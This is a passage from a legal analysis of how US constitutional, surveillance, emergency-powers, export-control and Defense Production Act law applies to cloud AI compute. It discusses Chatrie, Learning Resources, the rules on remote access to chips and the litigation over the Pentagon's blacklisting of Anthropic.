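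The reasoning matters more for the cloud than the holding does. Kagan compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the more a customer treats stored material as its own, the more likely courts will be to protect it.

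### Billing records, chip-hours, traffic and weights

A customer that rents AI chips leaves several kinds of information with the provider, and they do not all receive the same protection.

| Information | Closest precedent | Is obtaining it a search of the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | *Miller* | No |
| Chip-hours used and size of cluster | *Miller* and *Smith* | Probably not |
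| Internet addresses and volume of traffic | *Smith* | Usually not, but less certain for detailed logs |
| Content of traffic | *Katz* | Yes |
| Model weights and training data | *Chatrie* | Probably |

Lu made much the same distinction in 2025, before *Chatrie*. She argued that providers create usage records for routine business purposes, as telephone companies did with dialled numbers. *Chatrie* does little to protect such records, because a count of chip-hours shows how much computing a company bought, not where anyone sleeps or worships. But the phone records in *Carpenter* were also routine business records, so a court would have to consider how much the data revealed. Logs of traffic between individual chips might disclose a model's design, and no court appears to have classified them.

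Lu's case for protecting model weights and training data relied heavily on encryption. One court had compared encrypted files to the contents of a closed container, and she reasoned that a customer who keeps the only key has taken deliberate steps to exclude everyone else. Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a right to privacy because it resembles translating a text into another language, which gives the writer no additional protection. *Chatrie* makes that dispute less important. Location History data was protected even though Google could read it, so a customer probably doesn't need encryption to have a claim.

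An AI company's claim is still weaker than Chatrie's in one respect. The Court was concerned with surveillance of private life, and training a commercial model is a business activity. Companies generally have less privacy than individuals, as *Morton Salt* shows. Gorsuch's approach would help AI companies more than the Court's, because weights are valuable property and cloud contracts usually leave customers in control of their files.

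Regulators most want to know what a customer did with its computing time, and billing data cannot show this. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 per cent of theoretical speed, so a provider could tell from its invoices that a customer had bought enough. The invoices would not show whether the customer had trained one huge model, trained many small ones or answered questions from chatbot users. To find out, the government would have to ask the customer or have someone inspect the work, and inspection would reach the information the Fourth Amendment is most likely to protect.

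Lu suggests that chips could instead measure and report how much computing a customer used without revealing the data. That would expose less, but a compulsory meter could itself raise a Fourth Amendment issue. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car was a search. As in takings law, the government would have a better defence if manufacturers built the meter into new chips.

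The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds protections that do not depend on the Constitution. It covers companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public. Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment, a list close to the one in the cloud proposal. They need a court order for most other records and generally a warrant for stored content. The act also restricts what a provider may voluntarily give the government, so a reporting rule based on an older statute could conflict with it.

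### When a provider searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. But if the company acts for the government, its search must meet the same standard as a police search. This distinction matters most when a provider scans files before anyone has asked for a particular customer's data. When officials order a provider to hand over protected files, as in *Chatrie*, the government has conducted a search whatever the company's motives.

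Most of the case law concerns images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report the images they find but does not require them to search for such images. In one case, a federal appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it scanned for business reasons. In another, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent because no statute required it to scan.

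Lu therefore concludes that the 2024 cloud proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, since it required them to report what they knew but not to inspect their customers' work. The broad definition of knowledge slightly weakens that conclusion, because a provider afraid of a penalty might start inspecting. A law that ordered providers to examine training data would be much more vulnerable to challenge. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers look at the details of models their customers train, so they would struggle to claim that they had begun doing so for their own purposes. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* supports her on this point, since he wrote that the government conducted a search when it compelled Google to go through Chatrie's data.

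Even if a provider searches voluntarily, the government needs its own legal authority to look further than the provider did. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open files that software has flagged but no employee has opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required one, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. If a provider's software flagged a training run as suspicious, an official who then examined the model would face the same uncertainty. The Sixth Circuit relied on evidence that Google's matching of known images was very accurate, but a program that guesses a model's purpose would be much less reliable.

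### Consent in the terms of service

A search is lawful without a warrant if the customer voluntarily consents, so a provider might try to obtain consent in its contract. Courts disagree about whether this works. In 2020, a federal court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting the company's terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers had a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email even though the provider had reserved a right to look at it. A New York judge distinguished between a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing and one that made clear the company would actively help the police.

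Lu read the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that they leave customers in control of their data and give no notice of monitoring for law enforcement. She doubts that such terms amount to consent. *Chatrie* strengthens her argument, although the Court did not rule on consent. Alito pointed out that Google had told users it might share their location information with the authorities, but the majority still protected the data. Kagan noted that the prompt to switch on the service did not explain how precise the records would be or how Google might give them to the government.

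An AI laboratory's lawyers read its cloud contract and may negotiate it line by line, so the laboratory is in a different position from Chatrie. If it signed a contract under which the provider would inspect training runs above a certain size and report them to the Commerce Department, a court would have good reason to find that it had consented. Consent would be less clear if Congress required every provider to include that clause, because the laboratory could then refuse only by building its own data centre.

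### Hotel registers and the provider's own records

A provider also has its own right to keep its business records private, even when its customers have no privacy right in those records. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment details and to show the register to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could face six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were punished for refusing it. An administrative subpoena that the hotel could contest would have been enough, so the city did not need a warrant for every inspection. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register.

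A know-your-customer rule could therefore require providers to keep records, but inspectors could not demand to see them on the spot without some opportunity for review. The department would have to allow the same opportunity when it conducted the compliance assessments in the cloud proposal.

Regular reports are harder to classify, because *California Bankers* allowed them and *Patel* concerned surprise demands. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to file monthly reports on their hosts, including names, addresses and fees. He held that the companies had their own privacy interest in these records and that the city could not demand data on every host without suspicion. A reporting rule limited to very large training runs would be easier to defend than one requiring monthly data on every cloud customer.

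The government could avoid the *Patel* requirement if cloud computing were a "closely regulated" industry, whose members expect inspections. The Court has recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. In the scrapyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), it allowed warrantless inspections if they served a substantial interest, were necessary to the regulatory scheme, and followed rules that limited the inspector's discretion.

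Cloud providers do not fit this exception well. In *Patel*, the Court refused to add hotels, even though they had been regulated for centuries, because running one posed no clear and significant risk to the public. Most cloud customers use rented computers for ordinary business. The government would have a better case if Congress licensed only the largest AI clusters and found that models trained on them could cause serious harm. It would still have to explain why a subpoena was not enough. An operator could not move 100,000 chips in the few hours a scrapyard owner needs to sell stolen parts, so the best argument for a surprise inspection would be that the operator could delete the logs.

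## What Congress must authorise: emergency powers, export controls and agency rules

A reporting rule for cloud providers could satisfy the First and Fourth Amendments and still be unlawful if Congress never authorised it. The powers to tax and to regulate commerce belong to Congress, so a president or agency normally needs a statute to use them. Judges decide how much power the statute grants. In 2026 the Supreme Court interpreted the emergency law behind the proposed know-your-customer rule.

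### Tariffs and the word "regulate"

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit many kinds of transaction, including imports and exports, if they involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

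President Trump declared emergencies in 2025 over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the act. Most Canadian imports faced a 25 per cent duty, and goods from nearly every trading partner faced at least 10 per cent. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total duty on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that the government's case rested on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation", separated by sixteen others. He accepted that "regulate" is a broad word, but wrote that people do not usually take it to include taxing. Many statutes let officials regulate something, but the government could not name one in which that power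 included the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates share trading but cannot tax it.

Roberts noted that none of the other verbs in the act's sentence lets a president raise revenue. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would make part of the act unconstitutional. The government argued that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tariff is a different kind of measure because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. He did not decide what else a president may do to "regulate" imports.

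The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must show clear authority from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. The Court had used it in 2023 to block the cancellation of $430bn in student debt. Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, thought the doctrine applied with particular force to taxation. He noted that no president had used the act for tariffs in almost fifty years. He also refused to make an exception for emergencies, quoting the warning in the 1952 steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

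Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that he considered tariffs a traditional way of regulating imports. In 1975, an appeals court had read the same words in an earlier statute to allow some tariffs, and Congress reused those words two years later. Kavanaugh also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

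All six justices who joined Roberts's or Kavanaugh's opinion have applied the doctrine to domestic policy, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to this emergency power over foreign trade. A computing company challenging a rule about foreign customers would therefore need at least two votes beyond those three, and would have to win them mainly with arguments about the statute's wording.

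### Agencies' readings of statutes after Loper Bright

Most rules on computing come from agencies, which lost the benefit of *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). That decision left the Sixth Circuit free to strike down the net neutrality rules. In *Loper Bright*, herring-fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. The fisheries statute let the government require observers but did not say whether herring boats had to pay for them.

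In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves, and that ambiguity alone does not let an agency choose the meaning. Congress can still grant an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "appropriate" limits, and judges then check whether the agency stayed within the grant. Judges may also draw on the agency's expertise, and they give more weight to an interpretation the agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has held ever since. If the agency reverses its position, its interpretation loses much of that extra weight.

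### Foreign customers and domestic computing

The Commerce Department's proposal to make cloud providers verify foreign customers depends on a 2021 order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The argument for the proposal is that it is ordinary regulation of transactions. A foreign company that rents servers acquires a contractual right to use them, which is an interest in property. The act also lets the president require anyone to keep full records of a covered transaction and report on it. Banks already screen customers to comply with sanctions imposed under the same act.

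*Learning Resources* barely weakens this argument. Customer checks raise no revenue, and Roberts described the act's verbs as tools for sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which would cover an American provider with a customer in Shanghai. But a fee for each foreign account would probably fail for the same reason as the tariffs.

To find out which customers are foreign, providers would have to check all of them, including Americans. An opponent could object to this, but American customers would have to establish only their nationality, and a provider can hardly identify foreigners without asking. A more serious difficulty is that the act exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value, as well as the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., relied on these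 exceptions to block restrictions on TikTok. A foreign news site that rents a server could make a similar argument, but a laboratory that pays for thousands of chips to train a model is less clearly exchanging information.

The proposal's training reports come closer to supervising domestic computing because they cover activity inside American data centres. But they apply only to foreign customers, and the 2021 order addresses cyberattacks from abroad, so a court could find the foreign connection the statute requires.

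If a president declared an emergency over AI and required every American laboratory to obtain a licence before using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the government would have to identify a foreign interest in the transaction. It might point to an overseas fund that had invested in the data centre, and courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But foreigners own shares in most large American companies, so this argument would let a president impose licensing on much of the economy. The threat would also have to come largely from abroad, which is hard to show if the concern is that an American company's model will escape the company's control. At least six justices have reason to require clear authorisation from Congress for such a power, and Justice Kagan might reject it on an ordinary reading of the statute.

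### When a sale becomes an export

Export controls give the government firmer authority over AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export of goods, software and technology from the United States, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their "in-country transfer", meaning a change in their end use or end user within a foreign country.

Selling an Nvidia chip to a buyer in China fits this scheme easily because the chip goes to China. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, but the government also claims control over many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. It can therefore require a licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

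Renting is harder to classify because the chip stays where it is while the customer sends it data and receives results. For years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, advised that a company supplying computing capacity was not exporting anything to the user. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) adds that giving a foreign customer remote access to controlled technology, such as technical designs, can still be an export.

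Chinese companies used the distinction. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies* describes a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. It could not lawfully have bought those chips for use in China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

The Biden administration tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could import. It also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and companies could not be sure which parts still reflected official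 policy.

The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. A separate provision requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company.

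The threshold is fairly low. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed it. INF Tech's reported cluster would have been about seven times the threshold. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers many customers who could not train the largest models.

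Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to supply enough information, officials will presume the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

### Whether the new rule goes beyond the statute

The government's authority varies with what happens to the chips.

| Arrangement | November 2026 rule | Authority under the 2018 act |
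|---|---|---|
| A seller ships chips to a foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | Licence needed | Strong |
| A foreign data centre switches installed chips to those companies | Licence needed | Arguable |
| A foreign data centre continues an existing rental to those companies | Licence needed within 90 days | Weak |
| A data centre in the United States rents chips to a Chinese company | Not covered | Doubtful |

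A new shipment is an export or re-export, and officials have long set conditions on exports based on who will use the goods and for what. For chips already installed, the government relies on the definition of an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian data centre reassigns 1,000 chips from a local bank to a Chinese AI laboratory, it has arguably changed their end use. The data centre could respond that it is still the user, that it still uses the chips for rental, and that it has transferred nothing.

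That argument is stronger when an existing rental continues. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. But the government may not need a prohibition if its only sanction is to refuse the data centre more chips, which it can usually do anyway.

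The bureau's record also counts against it. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. Judges generally give little weight to a bill that has not passed, since legislators may have proposed it only to remove doubt. Under *Loper Bright*, the bureau's change of position helps a challenger more than the bill does.

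A 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now interprets those words to cover a data centre whose main remote user is Chinese, which would mean that some companies have been breaking the law for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about earlier projects contestable. *Loper Bright* concerned statutes rather than an agency's own regulations, so it does not settle the issue. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept a limited form of deference for regulations that are genuinely ambiguous, but said that courts should not defer to a new interpretation that unfairly surprises people. A company facing a penalty for a rental agreed in 2024 would have a good argument that the bureau's interpretation does so.

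Challengers may struggle to get a judge to consider any of these objections. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the court review that the Administrative Procedure Act normally provides. It also exempts them from the usual requirement to invite comments first, which is why the rule took effect before the public could respond. *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government could argue that the decision does not directly govern these cases. A challenger could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the bureau had acted entirely outside its powers, but the Supreme Court stressed in 2025 that the second argument rarely succeeds. A company could also raise its objections in its defence if the government tried to punish it.

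The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. This is unusual, and the export statute gives the job to the Commerce Secretary. But it helps challengers less than it may seem, because the Commerce Department issued the rule in its own name and a president may tell his officials what policy he wants.

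### What the bills in Congress would add

The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau power over remote access, which it previously thought it lacked. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not voted on its version by late November. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that before using the power, officials would have to find that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

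The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location. This could include a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The November rule does not cover such rentals because the chips never left the country. The bill would not apply to an American laboratory that trains a model in an American data centre. The IAPS policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

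Congress may act through its annual defence bill instead. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the committee leaders whose approval was needed agreed to add several chip measures to the bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced chips sent overseas be trackable. Both houses must still pass the defence bill, and measures left out of it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

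If the remote-access language becomes law, courts will no longer have to stretch the word "transfer" to uphold future controls on rented chips, but the statute would not retroactively authorise penalties for rentals that were lawful when the parties agreed to them.

### A government share of chip sales to China

Congress can fill most gaps in the president's authority by statute, but it cannot authorise a tax on exports. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." This ban is relevant to the money the Trump administration has sought from sales of AI chips to China.

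In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent share. The administration turned this share into an import tariff in January 2026. Chips made in Taiwan for Chinese buyers would enter the United States for testing, incur a 25 per cent duty and then leave for China.

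The original 15 per cent payment looks like a tax because it rises with the value of the sale. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125 per cent of the value of exported cargo. The government had defended it as a fee for port services, but the Court found that a cargo's value was a poor measure of how much an exporter used the port. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court had allowed a 25-cent charge for a stamp on each package of tobacco for export. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and its price did not depend on the tobacco's value. A fixed charge for inspecting AI chips might therefore survive where a share of revenue would not.

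The government can argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, so the money was part of a bargain. Courts accepted a similar argument about Medicare prices, but in those cases the government was buying the drugs. Here it would be selling permission that officials are supposed to grant or refuse on grounds of national security. The government can also point out that a chip that travels directly from Taiwan to China has not been "exported from any State", so the constitutional ban may not protect it.

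Routing H200s through the United States allowed the administration to collect an import duty, but it also gave the companies an answer to the argument that the constitutional ban on export taxes doesn't cover chips shipped from abroad, because the chips now leave from an American state. The Supreme Court said in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) that the ban covers duties imposed on goods because of their "exportation or intended exportation". The January tariff exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so it falls largely on chips that will be exported again. A judge might therefore treat it as an export tax, even though it is called an import duty. The government would answer that it collects the duty on arrival, before any export begins, and that the Constitution allows import duties.

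The 15 per cent arrangement faces a separate problem because the 2018 export statute forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. If officials will approve a licence only for an applicant that promises a share of its revenue, the payment is closely connected with their decision, although the government could argue that the companies would be paying on sales, after officials had considered the application. *Learning Resources* also makes judges less likely to read general language about regulation as granting a power to raise money.

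The import tariff avoids the fee ban because it relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this section allows licence fees on imports, and Roberts distinguished it from IEEPA because its wording is broader and another part of the section mentions duties. A challenger could still question how importing chips for a few days of testing threatens national security, but courts have usually deferred to presidents on what counts as a threat.

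### Who could challenge the payment

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Nvidia would be injured if it paid, but it would be challenging the arrangement that made the sale possible. If it won, officials could refuse its next licence, and the limits on court review would make that refusal hard to contest. Nvidia also has less at stake than before because, according to Eastland, it has stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

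Nvidia or AMD could instead pay and then seek a refund. Companies generally have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for money the government collected unlawfully. A dispute over the import duty would go to the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over cases arising from tariff laws, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Learning Resources*.

A chip designer that lost a licence for refusing to pay would have a simpler claim, since it would have no benefit to protect. An American AI developer that competes with Nvidia's Chinese customers would struggle to bring a claim, because its injury comes from the sale of the chips and a ruling against the payment would only make them cheaper for its competitors. Ordinary taxpayers usually cannot sue over how the government raises or spends money, and individual members of Congress usually cannot sue when a president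 ignores a statute. The small businesses that defeated the emergency tariffs could sue because they had to pay the duties and received no licence or other favour in return.

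## Orders to supply the government, blacklisting and seizure

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put the government's order for computing capacity first, even if the owner refuses to sell or has promised its chips to someone else. It does not let officials take over a data centre. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and then blacklisted the company instead.

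### How a priority order works

The president can require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to perform it before other contracts, if he finds the company capable of doing so. The act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Presidents delegate this power to departments. The Commerce Department has authority over most industrial goods and services, probably including cloud computing, and lets the Pentagon place orders under Commerce's rules. The Energy Department also holds part of the power. In September 2026 President Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

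Under the Commerce rules, an order proceeds as follows:

1. The buyer marks the order "DO" or "DX" and gives a specific delivery date. A DX order, reserved for the highest-priority programmes, outranks a DO order, and both outrank ordinary contracts.
2. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, or 10 for a DX order.
3. If it accepts, it reschedules other work as far as necessary to deliver on time.
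4. It passes the same rating on to its own suppliers for anything it needs to fill the order.
5. The buyer pays the contract price. The supplier may not charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order.

The act does not let the government dictate a low price, because price controls under it need separate authorisation from Congress.

A supplier must reject an order that it cannot fill by the requested date, and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also reject an order that would delay an earlier one of equal or higher rating. The supplier may refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment, if it does not supply the product or service, or if it makes the product only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. The Commerce Department can override these optional refusals. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000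 and up to a year in prison.

The own-use exception would help a company that runs data centres only for its own products. But Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by making a company reserve capacity for later defence orders. He can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for controls on general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition of using Title I at all.

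### An invented order for 6,000 chips

Suppose a provider has a cluster of 20,000 chips, and the Pentagon places a DO order to use 6,000 of them for 90 days from 1 March. The Pentagon agrees to pay the provider's usual rate of $3 per chip-hour, or $38.9m in total.

| Current use | Chips | Can a DO order displace it? | Can a DX order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1,000 | Nothing to displace | Nothing to displace |
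| Rentals the provider may interrupt | 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| One-year contract with an AI developer | 12,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier DO order from the Air Force | 4,000 | No | Yes |

The provider would start with the idle chips and the interruptible rentals, then take the remaining 2,000 from the AI developer. The developer would lose a sixth of its chips but might lose more than a sixth of its progress, because a training run designed for 12,000 connected chips has to stop and restart in a new configuration. If the provider needed three weeks to separate the chips securely, it would have to reject the March date and offer a later one.

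The developer probably could not recover its losses from the provider. The act protects companies from liability for obeying an order, and in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976) a federal appeals court relied on it to overturn a $24.5m award for airliners delivered late during the Vietnam War. A claim against the government would probably fail too, because the court in *Omnia* denied payment to a buyer whose steel the government had requisitioned.

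The answer is less certain if the provider is using the 12,000 chips to train its own model. The provider could cite the own-use exception, but that exception concerns products a company does not sell, and this provider sells computing time. The Pentagon would have a good argument that the provider's own training must wait too.

### Existing capacity and altered products

The government can most easily order chip-hours that a provider already sells. A company that only rents out servers could refuse a Pentagon order to design a new chip, because it does not supply that product. To expand capacity, the government would normally use Title III of the Defense Production Act, which provides loans, purchase commitments and subsidies.

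An order for an altered version of an existing product, such as a cloud service without its usual security features, is harder to classify. The test under the statute is whether the company is capable of the work, while the test under the Commerce rules is whether it already supplies the item. The military has used the act to buy goods made to its own specifications. One was the defoliant Agent Orange, though the chemical companies that made it to a military formula were already in the herbicide business. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of Agent Orange sought reimbursement for their settlement with veterans. The Supreme Court refused, holding that the act gives a supplier a defence against lawsuits but no right to have the government cover its losses.

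The law professor Alan Rozenshtein applied a similar distinction to Anthropic in an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*. The government might demand the existing model without contractual limits on its use, or it might demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Rozenshtein considered retraining the more extreme demand and thought there were arguments on both sides of the other. Anthropic could call its usage policy a regular term of sale, which a buyer must accept. The Pentagon could reply that it wanted the same product and that a supplier cannot use its terms to decide how the military fights.

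Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it supply a product it considered unsafe. It is therefore also uncertain whether the act could force a cloud provider to run Pentagon work that its usage policy barred. An order for ordinary computing time under the provider's standard terms would avoid that question.

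### Renewal until 11 December

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but the rule on price controls and the protection from lawsuits do not. The expiring parts lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them that November. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not award new priority-rated contracts during the gap, though they could arguably still place orders under existing rated contracts.

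The act was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record changes only the act's expiry date, moving it to 11 December 2026.

A House bill would extend the act to 2031 and narrow Title I by letting the president use priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August. Presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at a time, so the limit would matter mainly if courts required a real connection between the emergency and the order.

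### The blacklisting of Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic concerned access to a model, not to computing capacity. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

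On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that he threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether one would have been lawful.

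The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She also ruled that it had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She held that the designation violated one of the two statutes and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors.

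Judge Lin thought the February threat undermined the government's case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards. Government lawyers also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

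On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, and Katsas accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

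### How the two rulings fit together

The orders can both apply because they cover different actions. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion, including as a subcontractor, from the Pentagon purchases covered by the second statute. The California ruling removed the first designation and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. A defence contractor may therefore be unable to put Claude into a military system but free to use it for its own accounting.

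The statute in the California case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the Washington case refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

The difference in wording cannot explain the disagreement about free speech. Both courts considered much the same events, but Judge Lin saw a punishment for public criticism, while the appeals court saw a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. Neither court has to follow the other, since appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense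 Supply Risk Ban*.

The second statute expressly covers cloud computing services, so the Pentagon could use it against a cloud provider. Katsas's concern about interruption may be even more persuasive in that case, because a cloud provider can often disconnect a customer's servers. Judge Lin found that Anthropic, by contrast, could not enforce its usage policy by technical means once the military had the model. A provider would weaken the case for excluding it by promising not to cut off a military customer without notice.

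### Seizure after Youngstown

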